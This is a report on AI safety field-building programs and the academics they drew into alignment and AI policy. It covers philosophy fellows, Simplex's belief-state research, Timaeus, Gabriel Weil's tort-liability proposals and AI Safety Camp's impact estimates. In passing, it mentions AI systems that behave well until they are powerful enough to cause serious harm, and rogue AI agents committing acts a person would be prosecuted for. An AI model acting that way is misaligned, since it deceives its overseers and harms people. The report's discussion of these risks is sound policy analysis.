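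They joined an existing group. Herman Cappelen, who was not a CAIS fellow, had set up the University of Hong Kong's AI&Humanity Lab with a large grant from the university and, as he explains in *Philosophy of AI*, also directs a master's degree in AI, ethics and society. The lab lists Hong as a postdoctoral fellow, and the university lists Sharadin among the staff of the master's degree. Sharadin also organised a workshop for March 2024 on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare AI systems.

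In *Post-doctoral Fellow in AI welfare*, the University of Hong Kong advertised a two-year job from August 2025 under Goldstein's supervision. Applicants needed a doctorate in philosophy, so the job would probably keep someone in the discipline while changing what they study. Goldstein is also a senior visiting scholar at Forethought, which studies how the world should prepare for advanced AI. According to Forethought's *Simon Goldstein*, he worked on philosophical logic before AI. He now studies whether AI systems should have rights and whether countries could govern AI together.

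Much of this lies outside alignment research. A program meant to get more people working on how to control AI systems might count only Thornley and perhaps Harding as successes, because Goldstein and Long went on to neighbouring subjects. CAIS included moral status among its topics, so it would presumably count all four.

### Would they have written about AI anyway?

Some of the fellows would have worked on AI without the fellowship. Rutgers University reports that Kirk-Giannini had turned part of his research to AI and ethics years earlier, as a graduate student. Long had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied existential risks, while finishing his doctorate. His interest in machine minds also goes back to that time, according to Roots of Progress' *Robert Long*. CAIS may still have given both of them time and collaborators.

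Goldstein and D'Alessandro are better evidence of the program's value. Goldstein came from logic, and D'Alessandro's earlier papers, as listed by the University of Oxford, were mostly about mathematical proof and explanation. Both began publishing on AI safety during the fellowship and were still doing so two years later.

Thornley clearly changed direction, but his case is harder to judge. He released his first CAIS paper, on what rationality requires of agents, on 20 February 2023, within two months of the fellowship's start. He either worked very quickly or had already been thinking about the subject. People who care about future generations often worry about human extinction, so moving into AI alignment was a smaller change for him than for a logician. After the fellowship he went to Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which was itself interested in AI. The institute's research agenda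 *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* cites his work along with papers by Gallow, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini.

The timing makes it hard to tell, in every case, whether the fellowship led a philosopher to work on AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about two months before the fellows started, and many philosophers with no connection to CAIS took up AI over the following year. Academics can also start writing about AI without changing jobs, so there may be no clear decision to ask them about, as there is when an engineer leaves a bank for an alignment nonprofit.

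On the other hand, philosophers leave an unusually good record of what they work on. CAIS could compare fellows with narrowly rejected applicants, as Thomas-Walters proposes, by measuring the share of each group's papers that dealt with AI before and after 2023. ChatGPT should have affected both groups about equally, and the comparison wouldn't require a survey.

### Why this may be the cheapest form of retention

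An alignment nonprofit has to raise money for its researchers' salaries every year. Universities pay philosophers to teach and do research, and mostly let them choose the topic. If a professor chooses to work on AI because of a fellowship, the program pays only for the fellowship, and the university funds the work afterward.

The twelve fellows did about seven years of work in total during the program. If eight of them then spent a third of their time on AI for three years, that would add another eight years. Even if the fellowship had used the whole grant of $1,433,000, the cost would be roughly $96,000 per year of work. If half of the later work would have happened anyway, the cost rises to about $130,000. Both figures would fall if the fellows kept working on AI for longer.

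The fellows may also reach people that a nonprofit would not. One editor can encourage dozens of authors, and a professor teaches new students each year. Moving into AI is also less risky for the academics, because they can try it for seven months and still have a career if it goes badly. CAIS has kept this approach in its later fellowship for law, economics and international relations. For example, an associate professor at the University of Georgia School of Law will spend three months with CAIS in San Francisco, according to the school's page *Turner, Christian*.

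But what makes it easy for academics to take up AI also makes it easy to drop. Laskowski doesn't have to write another paper on honest machines, and his career at Maryland may go just as well if he returns to metaethics full time. Counting papers on AI each year would show this kind of attrition.

### Whether it changes technical work

The stronger doubt about academics who try to bridge the two fields is whether people who build AI systems use their work. CAIS intended the fellows' ideas to guide technical research, but there is little public evidence so far that they have. The research agenda that cites four of the fellows came from an institute of philosophers and economists that employed Thornley. Gallow's doubts about instrumental convergence appear in an article by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, one of whom was in the same cohort. These citations show that the fellows influenced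 other philosophers and each other.

Journals are slow as well. Thornley shared a draft on the shutdown problem in October 2023, and *Philosophical Studies* published it the following June. Frontier labs can release several models in that time. Thornley avoided some of the delay by posting his work online first, but academics still need journal articles for promotion.

Philosophers who want to influence what a company does can work there. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)*, David Chalmers mentions Lisa Miracchi Titus, a former tenured associate professor at the University of Pennsylvania who works on AI policy at Meta. Someone in her position may hear about a decision before the company makes it, which a professor reading the published results usually can't. She also has less freedom to criticise her employer in print.

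CAIS looked for people with a different background when it wanted technical research. In the same FIG round in which Thornley offered to supervise, Hendrycks asked for people who had taken several deep learning courses and co-written a conference paper. Few of the 2023 fellows would have met those requirements when their fellowship began.

Still, Thornley and Harding show that a philosopher's work can deal closely with how AI systems work. Harding's fellowship paper, in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, is about what it takes for part of a language model to represent something, such as a grammatical category. Interpretability researchers often make such claims, and if their standard for "represents" is too loose, they may mistake a coincidence for a model's plans. Thornley has gone further and now works on how models are trained. Unlike most work in population ethics, his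 proposal could be shown to fail by an experiment.

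## Founding a research organisation: Simplex and Timaeus

Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, and Paul Riechers, a physicist, gave up academic careers to found Simplex, whereas the CAIS philosophers could take up AI without leaving their universities. Simplex studies what AI models represent internally. PIBBSS counts Simplex among its successes, although Shai and Riechers were already working together when PIBBSS's support began.

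### How a neuroscientist and a physicist came to AI

Shai had studied the brain for over a decade, most recently at Stanford, where he trained rats on simple tasks to learn how expectations affect what they see. In *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (Filan, 2024), he said that ChatGPT shocked him when he tried it about a week after its release. He had believed that intelligent behaviour depended on details of the brain such as feedback loops and the complicated branches of neurons, but ChatGPT could hold a conversation even though its structure was much simpler. GPT-4 followed within months, and he began to think about leaving neuroscience.

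Riechers earned a doctorate in theoretical physics from the University of California, Davis. According to MATS, he then spent five years as a research fellow in Singapore. His speciality was computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that his supervisor, Jim Crutchfield, had helped develop. The progress of AI unsettled him, but he didn't think he had anything to contribute.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student in London who looks for academics with ideas that might help alignment, thought otherwise. He wrote to Riechers out of the blue to say that computational mechanics was the answer to AI safety. Riechers thought he sounded crazy. Shai had met Gietelink Oldenziel at a social event. He had known the theory for years but had never managed to use it in neuroscience, and he doubted that it applied to AI.

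Both men objected that computational mechanics describes systems that change over time, whereas a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, passes its input through a stack of layers in one direction. Riechers changed his mind when he saw that the model's predictions change over time as it processes more of a text. Around the same time, after a frustrating day with the rats, Shai contacted Sarah Marzen, another specialist in the theory. By late 2023 the four were working out how to apply the theory to neural networks.

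Riechers was about to take a post in Spain that would have led to tenure. He turned it down.

### What the programs paid for

Riechers asked people he knew at Google and elsewhere how he could contribute. They suggested MATS but warned that it might be too junior for him. He took part in early 2024 and found it very useful, because he knew little about the practical side of machine learning and was surrounded by people who understood it.

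Shai became an affiliate of PIBBSS, which had started its affiliate program at the beginning of 2024 and soon had five affiliates. His first paper on transformers, from May of that year, lists both Simplex and PIBBSS as his affiliations. In the interview that Filan published in September, Shai said he had been an affiliate for six months.

In its call for the first affiliates, PIBBSS offered $5,000 a month for six months, with a possible extension to a year. It also offered quarterly retreats, regular research calls, computing power and office space. Applicants needed a strong prior understanding of AI risk, so the program was for people who had already begun moving into alignment. PIBBSS hoped, among other things, that affiliates would found new research groups.

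PIBBSS later estimated the full cost of an affiliate at about $50,000 for six months, including a standard salary of $30,000. Some of the rest paid for engineering help, which academics from theoretical fields often lack. PIBBSS says this help greatly improved the quality and speed of Shai's experiments. Its research manager, Lucas Teixeira, became a co-author of the paper.

The timing of the funding probably mattered as much as the amount. In mid-2024 Simplex had two people, a first donation and $30,000 in promised grants, and wanted to hire four more people. Shai had left a postdoc for an organisation that could hardly pay him. He credits PIBBSS with helping both founders start Simplex. They needed funding for those months, though they might have found it elsewhere.

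### What an observer must remember

Computational mechanics, which grew out of chaos theory, studies how much of the past an observer must remember to predict the future as well as possible. If two histories lead to the same probabilities for everything that could follow, the observer can forget which one happened.

One example is a source that produces an endless string of digits repeating the pattern 0, 1, random digit. The source is always in one of three hidden states: about to produce the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random digit. An observer who knows the pattern but starts reading at an unknown point has to work out which state the source is in.

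| Digits seen so far | Chance that the fixed 0 is next | Chance that the fixed 1 is next | Chance that the random digit is next | Chance of reading a 1 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The three chances for the hidden states make up the observer's belief. If η is the belief written as a row of numbers, then after a new digit x it becomes

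η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

Here T(x) is a table of the probabilities of moving from each hidden state to each other one while producing x, and **1** is a column of ones. The formula applies Bayes' rule at each digit, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The first and last rows of the table show the same chance of reading a 1 next but very different beliefs. An observer who has just seen 0, 1 knows that another 0 and 1 will follow the random digit, while one who has seen nothing does not. So a model that kept only its guess about the next digit would predict later digits less well. Companies train language models mainly to predict the next token (a word or part of one), and the theory implies that to do this well a model must track a whole belief about the source of the text.

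Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this on a small transformer in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained it on strings of the letters A, B and C from a source with three hidden states, without giving it the states themselves. A belief about three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For this source, the theory predicts that the points form a fractal of triangles within triangles.

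The model's internal activity at each position was a list of 64 numbers. The researchers looked for a linear map from those numbers to the correct beliefs, and found a flat plane within the activity that contained the fractal. A fit that uses enough numbers can sometimes produce almost any shape, so they ran two checks. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%, and when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fractal collapsed to a point.

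A second experiment used a source where many different beliefs lead to the same guess about the next digit. The true beliefs explained 95% of the variation in the distances between the model's internal states, while the next-digit guesses alone explained 31%. The model therefore kept information about the more distant future, as the theory predicted.

This was a striking result for two people who had recently come from other fields, but the models were tiny. Their training data came from sources with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, whereas a commercial language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens. The experiments also didn't show that the models used these beliefs to make their predictions.

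### Simplex in 2025 and 2026

By July 2025 the Astera Institute was funding Simplex to build a larger team. In a progress report that month, Simplex (2025) described three further results. The first concerns how a model adapts to its prompt. The researchers trained a transformer on sequences from 29 coins, each with a different chance of heads, and then showed it tosses of the fair one. Its predictions at first got worse, because a few heads in a row made a biased coin look likely, and improved only after more tosses. The theory had predicted this pattern. The second result explains how a transformer updates beliefs even though it reads all the earlier tokens at once, and the third shows that some networks represent beliefs in a form that resembles the mathematics of quantum physics.

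One worry about the 2024 result was that ordinary text has too many possible hidden states for any model to represent a full belief about them. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) partly answered this in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They trained transformers on five independent sources whose outputs were merged into single tokens. A joint belief about all five sources needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. The trained models used about ten. Early in training, the models tended to represent separate beliefs even when the sources were linked and this made their predictions worse.

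Researchers outside Simplex have since built on this. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the behaviour of agents that react to one another. When they replaced a model's belief about one agent with a different belief, its predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied. The model was therefore using its beliefs in that case, but the method did not work for every process they tried. Fernando Rosas, whom PIBBSS supported as an affiliate in 2024, co-authored both 2026 papers. He now lists XOR Labs in London as an affiliation, along with his three universities.

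Shai and Riechers have had two years of good results, but mostly on artificial data. It is less clear whether any of this holds for the models people use. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for similar shapes in large language models and treated their existence there as an open question. Shai and Riechers hope their theory will eventually give safety researchers reliable ways to test their tools, and perhaps a way to predict how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations.

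### Murfet, who needed no fellowship

Daniel Murfet was a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who worked on algebraic geometry and logic. According to PIBBSS, Gietelink Oldenziel found him too. PIBBSS isn't a neutral source on this, since Gietelink Oldenziel sits on its board, but it doesn't credit a fellowship with finding Murfet.

Murfet saw a use in alignment for singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that Yevgeny Liokumovich later worked on during his PIBBSS summer. In October 2023 a team of four that included Gietelink Oldenziel founded Timaeus to pursue Murfet's research agenda. Murfet stayed at his university at first but, by his own account in MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus. He still held that post in December 2025, and ML Anthology lists a 2026 conference paper he wrote with Jesse Hoogland, one of the founders.

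The theory lets researchers measure how complex a solution a model has learned by making many small random changes to the trained model's parameters and seeing how its errors respond. In its review of 2024, Timaeus reported that small language models learn in distinct stages, some of which do not show up in the usual plot of error during training. It had also scaled the method to models with billions of parameters. With the UK's AI Security Institute, it was studying whether the method can distinguish a model that has memorised the answers to a safety test from one that has learned something general. Timaeus had started with $145,000, and for 2025 it had eight people and about $2.5 million.

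Murfet's case shows that a senior academic can enter alignment, and give an organisation its whole research direction, because one person got in touch. A fellowship might have added little, since he already had a salary and the theory was his own field.

But a program did help build the organisation around him. Hoogland, a physicist by training, had been through MATS before he co-founded Timaeus. Simplex's history is similar. Gietelink Oldenziel made the first contact, and the programs provided money, engineering and colleagues who knew machine learning. A mathematician with a university post can do without most of that support for a while, but Shai was at the end of a postdoc and probably couldn't.

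PIBBSS seems to have drawn a similar lesson. Its appeal said it had hired researchers to begin scouting for affiliates, and offered donors a month of "horizon scanning", part of its search for talent, for about $20,000. That would be a low price for finding another researcher like Murfet, but the odds are hard to judge because nobody has published how many academics Gietelink Oldenziel wrote to without success.

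### What a head count misses

Simplex employs researchers besides its founders, which a list of alumni would miss because it counts Shai as one person who stayed in alignment, the same as a fellow who joined an existing team. The February 2026 paper lists seven people employed by Simplex, five of whom are not founders. Simplex also paid for Levinson's work through a scholarship, and ran a weekend-style research contest with PIBBSS and another organisation, Apart. Eight teams entered, and one participant found that an older type of neural network represents beliefs in the same way.

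Shai agreed to take on MATS scholars while he was still an affiliate, and by 2025 Simplex had mentored fellows at MATS and PIBBSS. MATS's *Paul Riechers, Adam Shai* advertises projects for people who are strong in mathematical modelling or machine learning engineering, so a physicist can start with the modelling she already knows.

The founders also bring in people from their home fields. Marzen worked on the 2024 paper from a natural sciences department in California. Liam Carroll wrote his master's thesis in mathematics under Murfet in 2021 and later joined the Gradient Institute as an AI safety researcher, in a post that Timaeus helps fund. Neither would appear in the alumni records of a program that had supported only the founder.

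Not all of this is a gain for the field, since some of Simplex's staff might have worked on alignment anyway and the money might have gone to another safety group. Adding up programs' successes can also count the same work twice. PIBBSS presents the 2024 transformer paper by Shai, Marzen and colleagues as a result of its support for Shai, and MATS lists the same paper as the work of its fellow Riechers.

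Ryan Kidd of MATS, who gave PIBBSS $25,000, wrote in a comment on its fundraising appeal that people who connect theory with experiment sometimes start new lines of research. He said that these people often take years to develop and that few safety organisations advertise jobs for them, so those who succeed usually build their own organisations. He thought they needed 12 to 24 months of support, much longer than the ten weeks of MATS or a PIBBSS summer. A program that judged itself by how many alumni had jobs after six months would have little reason to accept them.

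### Why the best alumni are a poor guide

In its appeal, PIBBSS names Shai, Rosas, Liokumovich and the lawyer Gabriel Weil, out of about 50 fellows and six affiliates. PIBBSS chose whom to mention, as it did on its front page, and any program with dozens of participants will have some impressive ones.

Luck also plays a large part when successes are this rare. Suppose each participant has a 2% chance of founding an important organisation. A program with 50 participants would still have a 36% chance of producing no founders. Of two equally good programs, one could easily have an organisation like Simplex to show donors while the other had none.

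Simplex is even weaker evidence for the summer fellowship, because Shai came through the affiliate program. One founder among six affiliates is a high rate, but PIBBSS had picked those six for their promising research and knowledge of AI risk. The 2022 summer fellows were mostly newcomers and had three months.

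## From a fellowship to law and policy: Gabriel Weil and others

Gabriel Weil taught torts (the law of compensation for harm) and environmental law at Touro University in New York. He had not worked on AI risk before his one summer with PIBBSS, in 2023. Three years later, reporters quote him on who should pay when an AI system causes damage, and he has advised legislators on the same question.

### How a climate lawyer found his subject

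Weil worked on climate policy, including for the White House Council on Environmental Quality, before he became a professor, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Prof Gabriel Weil*. Much of climate policy aims to make people pay for harm they cause to others, as does his AI proposal.

Weil said in Touro Law Center's *Faculty Spotlight Gabriel Weil* that he had known about AI risk for several years but had not seen a role for himself. The fellowship quickly taught him the technical side. He then found that people without legal training were already discussing whether liability could reduce AI risk, but were ignoring how tort law works. Because he knew tort law, he could start contributing almost at once.

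This is stronger evidence than most testimonials, because Weil explains what he learned and what he did with it. But he was already interested in catastrophic risks, and he might have started working on AI without help after ChatGPT came out. He has since joined the PIBBSS board, so any later praise of the program would count for less.

### Paying for disasters that nobody could pay for

A company that releases a dangerous AI system keeps the profits, while strangers bear much of the risk. Under negligence law, an injured stranger must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which is hard while nobody agrees on what that means for AI. A company might also take every customary precaution and still release something dangerous.

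Weil would therefore make developers strictly liable, so they would pay for the harm their systems cause no matter how careful they were. Developers would then have a financial reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including ones a court would never have thought to demand.

Strict liability doesn't work for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than its assets and insurance cover, and nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone. Weil points out in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that damage beyond what a company can pay gives it no additional financial reason to prevent a disaster.

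His solution is punitive damages, which courts normally add to compensation to punish very bad conduct. Weil would have courts award them when an AI system causes harm that the company can pay for but that could easily have become an uninsurable catastrophe. The company would then pay for the risk it took as well as the harm it caused.

Suppose a flaw in a system has probability q of causing a catastrophe with losses H, and probability p of causing a smaller incident that ends up in court. The company bears the full expected cost of the catastrophe if the punitive damages D for the smaller incident are

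D = qH / p

Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a system with a flaw that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million. The same flaw has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $2 million accident. Under strict liability alone, the company expects to pay about $520,000, because a catastrophe can cost it no more than the $50 billion it has, so it would not spend $5 million to fix the flaw. With punitive damages of $10 billion for the smaller accident, it expects to pay about $100 million, so it would fix the flaw.

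Weil now adds compulsory insurance to the plan. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, which describes a talk he gave at Harvard in February 2026, the required coverage would increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. An insurer would then have to price the risk in advance, and a start-up with few assets could not put other people at risk without paying for it.

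One weakness of the plan is that courts have no good way to estimate the chance of catastrophe. In this example, if the court put the chance at one in a million, the right award would fall from $10 billion to $1 billion. Either award would also be hundreds or thousands of times the ordinary damages. The US Supreme Court wrote in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards much above nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, so Weil's plan might need courts to count the harm that could have happened.

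Punitive damages also depend on a smaller accident happening first. Alignment researchers worry about systems that behave well until they are powerful enough to do serious damage, and such a system might never cause a smaller accident that could lead to punitive damages.

### Who objects, and Weil's reply

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argued in 2025 for a federal moratorium on state AI rules. He thought different liability rules in each state would hold back innovation and hurt smaller developers. He also thought judges and state governments lacked the technical expertise to apply such rules consistently, and that norms for AI were too new for tort law to rely on.

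In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) replied that Frazier had understated the limits of federal regulation. He argued that liability has the advantage of working even when people disagree widely about how likely the risks are. A regulator has to decide how dangerous a model is before its release, whereas under liability a developer who is sure that its model is safe can release it and pay nothing if it is right.

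This is a good answer for ordinary harms, which a court can measure after they happen. It is less convincing for punitive damages, because the court has to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, and that chance is what people disagree about.

Gilrein (2026), writing to Rhode Island legislators for the technology industry group TechNet, raised a different objection, that liability without regard to care removes the incentive to invest in safety. The usual economic analysis implies the opposite, since a developer that pays for every accident saves money by preventing accidents. TechNet's stronger point is that the law usually reserves strict liability for inherently dangerous activities. A general-purpose technology brings society many benefits that its developer is never paid for, so making the developer pay for all of the harm could discourage useful systems.

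Judges may well agree with TechNet. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo said courts were unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they saw AI as socially useful, so Weil's proposal probably needs new legislation.

### From a paper to a bill

Weil's paper came out in 2024, and Vox covered it. Open Philanthropy recommended a $19,783 grant for his research, and part of the money paid for a research assistant. He remained a professor at Touro, which gave him a new course on law and AI to teach, and took on a policy role as a non-resident senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI.

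Weil is known to have come closest to changing the law in Rhode Island. In January 2025, three state representatives introduced a bill to make AI developers liable for harm to people who were not using the system. Weil strongly supported the bill that February in *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224* (2025). He argued that if a human would be liable for doing something, the victim should still have a remedy when an AI system does it.

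The bill was milder than his own proposal. According to the Rhode Island General Assembly, developers would not be liable if the user had caused the harm negligently or intentionally, or if the system had met the standard of care that applies to a human doing the same task. Even so, the state Senate did not pass it that year. A committee held the Senate version for further study in March 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025).

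A strict liability bill with the same title came before the House in 2026. TechNet and the Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026), which represents 6,280 businesses, opposed it. In New York, BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025) lists a similar bill that was in committee in January 2026. Weil's support for the first Rhode Island bill is well documented, but there is no public sign that he had a part in the New York one. Strict liability is much older than his paper, so a bill that uses it need not have come from him.

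### Liability in the autumn of 2026

By October 2026 Weil was a law professor at the University of Houston, and his subject, AI liability, had become a national policy issue. In March the White House had told Congress to avoid open-ended liability rules for AI, The Fulcrum reported. By autumn, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks were arguing that liability under existing law would work better than new safety rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland 2026).

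Weil agrees about liability but thinks existing law is too weak. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), he warns that an AI agent, which acts with little human direction, might do something a person would be prosecuted for, and that current law might hold nobody responsible. The main US hacking law, for instance, requires proof of intent. At the end of October, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026), he called for three legal changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

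Two proposals in Congress move partway toward Weil's position. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, which is close to a negligence rule. Representative Lori Trahan's draft is closer to Weil's position because it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model bill that would impose strict liability when the most powerful systems cause a catastrophe.

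It is hard to say how much of this Weil caused. AI agents had begun to cause real problems by then, and legislators would probably have turned to liability without him. PIBBSS can fairly claim to have helped him start work on the question three years before these proposals appeared in Congress. In its funding appeal, PIBBSS went further and credited him with having "established" tort law as a plausible way to reduce existential risk from AI, although by his own account others were discussing liability before he arrived.

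### Angelou, Ammann and the UK's AI Security Institute

Eleni Angelou was in the same PIBBSS cohort as Weil but began by studying the models themselves. According to Nora and Dusan, she tested how easily prompts could steer language models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. This grew into a paper on how researchers should study such models. She compared studying their behaviour, as a psychologist might, with examining their internals, as a neuroscientist would. She also drew on the philosophy of science to ask how mature the arguments about AI risk are.

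By February 2026 she was a winter fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an AI policy research organisation. Her earlier questions are useful there, since the value of a rule requiring companies to test their models depends on the quality of the tests. But the post was another fellowship, so it is weaker evidence of a lasting move than Weil's two professorships.

Nora Ammann, who was never a fellow, took a third route. She co-founded PIBBSS in 2021 and directed it until spring 2024. Her background was in political theory, complex systems and the philosophy of science. PIBBSS reported in its appeal that she had become a technical specialist for Safeguarded AI, a program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), while remaining president of the PIBBSS board. ARIA is a public body, but it funds research and does not write rules, so her work there is closer to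 alignment research than to policymaking.

The same problem comes up with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that does a lot of technical research. PIBBSS says that some of its alumni went to work there but doesn't name them or say how many. ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, names three alumni at the institute (Alexander Davies, Jai Patel and Tom Reed) and one at its American counterpart (Gabriel Mukobi) in its *Alumni outcomes*.

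### Does a move into policy count as staying?

PIBBSS's organisers listed Weil among the highlights of 2023 as a law professor who had moved into "AI alignment", although he studies who should pay for accidents, not how to build safer systems. ERA also counts policy work as a success, and about 11 of the 27 alumni it features are at law or policy organisations such as GovAI and RAND.

The table shows how the known totals change without these jobs. The second row assumes that the three PIBBSS alumni who were last reported in the field in 2024, or soon after their fellowships, were still in it in 2026.

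| Group | Known to work on AI risk | Without law and policy |
|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS fellows of 2023 and 2024 | 3 of 30 (10%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| The same fellows, with three more assumed to have stayed | 6 of 30 (20%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |
| Alumni featured by ERA | 27 of 27 (100%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

Also leaving out the four people at government institutes would reduce ERA's total to 12, or 44%. ERA chose these 27 from more than 200 fellows, so none of its percentages is a retention rate. The list is also partly out of date. It places Claire Dennis at GovAI, but according to her profile on the same page, she now works on AI governance at Microsoft.

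Calling Weil's move attrition makes little sense, because he never did technical alignment research and the fellowship moved him from climate policy to AI risk. But when someone spends two years learning to study the inside of neural networks and then takes a job drafting legislation, alignment research loses a trained person, even if the government gains an official who understands the technology.

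Moves from a fellowship into law or policy may be fairly common. In a 2024 survey, MATS found that many of its alumni were pursuing academia or considering government and policy work. One respondent already worked on AI policy for the US government and wanted to continue. Another was thinking of moving into governance because so few people there had technical knowledge.

MATS's main figure from that survey, 78%, combines people in alignment jobs with people doing alignment research independently. A government official who worked only on policy would fit neither group and so would lower the figure, whereas PIBBSS would list the same person as a success. Programs could avoid this by publishing two numbers, one for alignment research and one for all work on AI risk. The gap would show how many people had moved into policy and other work outside alignment research.

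## AI Safety Camp and Refine: an outside evaluation and an organiser's own verdict

Most of what is known about PIBBSS and CAIS alumni comes from the organisations themselves. AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, instead paid a research consultancy to find out how many of its participants had become AI safety researchers. Refine was a much smaller program, and its organiser publicly concluded that it had failed by the standard he set for it. Both programs' results look poor beside the figures that other programs advertise, mainly because the consultancy and the organiser asked harder questions.

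### Who joins the camp

AI Safety Camp is online and part-time. Participants join a team, work on one project for about three months and present the result. For the 2026 round, AI Safety Camp's *11th edition* listed 27 projects and a commitment of ten hours a week, which people can combine with a job or a degree. One project was recruiting social scientists to help improve safety tests for AI models. Another, on the psychological risks of chatbots, was open to entry-level researchers.

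Some people do arrive from other fields. Marcel Mir joined the 2024 camp soon after a master's degree in law, and his team worked on how AI developers could meet a European requirement to disclose their training data. He called the camp his "gate into AI governance" and was about to move to Brussels to work for the Center for Democracy and Technology. In early 2026 Erik Leklem wrote that the camp had helped push him from a US government career in national security into AI safety. But Mir had already written his thesis on the EU's AI Act, and Leklem's government work had included AI governance. Both commented on pages where AI Safety Camp was asking for donations.

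Charlie Steiner, an independent alignment researcher with a doctorate in physics, interviewed a sample of participants and mentors in early 2022 for *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*. He found the camp full of people who had already spent one to three years thinking about alignment, mostly through private study and local groups. They used it to test whether the work suited them and to have something to show employers. Some decided that alignment was not for them, which Steiner considers a success of a kind, though it would lower any retention figure.

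### How Arb counted new researchers

AI Safety Camp's organisers commissioned the evaluation from the consultancy Arb Research, as Holton and Yagudin (2024) disclosed in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*. The organisers added in a comment that they had paid $10,000 for it. Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had both attended the camp and had friends in its community. Sam Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the organisers, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, could comment before publication.

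Arb had even closer ties to the camp. AI Safety Camp lists Arb among the organisations that grew out of camp conversations, and the successes in the assessment include one of Arb's directors, Leech, whom it names as a typical example of a researcher the camp produced.

Holton began with a survey of participants from every camp. Only 24 of 249 replied, or about 10%. Four of the 24 (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, though another passage of the assessment puts the number at five. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. The survey barely narrows down the rate among all participants, which, counting four, could be anywhere from 1.6%, if the camp was pivotal for none of the 225 people who did not reply, to 92%, if it was pivotal for all of them.

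For the second method, which didn't depend on replies, Holton's team looked up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. These camps had all run online and were long enough ago for careers to have developed. The team found that 21 of the 101 (20.8%) had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had published at least one thing since, excluding the camp project and anything that followed from it.

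Some of those 21 would probably have published anyway, so Holton excluded everyone with earlier research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people, or 7.9%, who had plausibly turned toward AI safety after the camp. He estimated, with 70% confidence, that the figure for future camps would be 5 to 10%.

This was more than Holton had expected, because he had thought virtually everyone would already be on the way into AI safety. He named Fabien Roger, by then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, as typical of the eight, and Alex Mallen of the research group EleutherAI as probably the most impactful.

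The estimate is reasonable but rough. Eight of 101 people is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%. A test based on publications misses people who advise governments or joined companies that publish little. There was also no comparison group, and ChatGPT came out between the sixth camp and the assessment, so some of the eight may have turned to AI safety for the same reasons as many people who never attended.

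Holton and Yagudin do not break down their results by discipline, which is the biggest gap for people from distant fields. The eight may include biologists or lawyers, or may all be programmers.

### What a new researcher costs

The organisers had proposed spending between $60,000 and $300,000 a year. Holton assumed 100 participants a year and divided the budget by the number of new researchers:

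cost per new researcher = annual budget / (participants × conversion rate)

| Annual budget | Conversion rate | New researchers | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 10% | 10 | $6,000 |
| $60,000 | 5% | 5 | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | 10% | 10 | $30,000 |
| $300,000 | 5% | 5 | $60,000 |

The assessment's main estimate, $12,000 to $30,000, comes from the two middle rows. In early 2026 AI Safety Camp asked for $126,000 to cover the basic costs of its twelfth edition, which gives a similar range of $12,600 to $25,200 on the same assumptions.

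These assumptions combine future budgets with a conversion rate from older camps. The first camp had 32 participants besides its project leaders, and the ninth had 130. A bigger camp may have to accept people who are less likely to become researchers. The price also leaves out the participants' time. Steiner estimates that each project took about 100 hours, so 100 participants would put in 10,000 hours, or 1,000 to 2,000 for each new researcher, mostly without pay.

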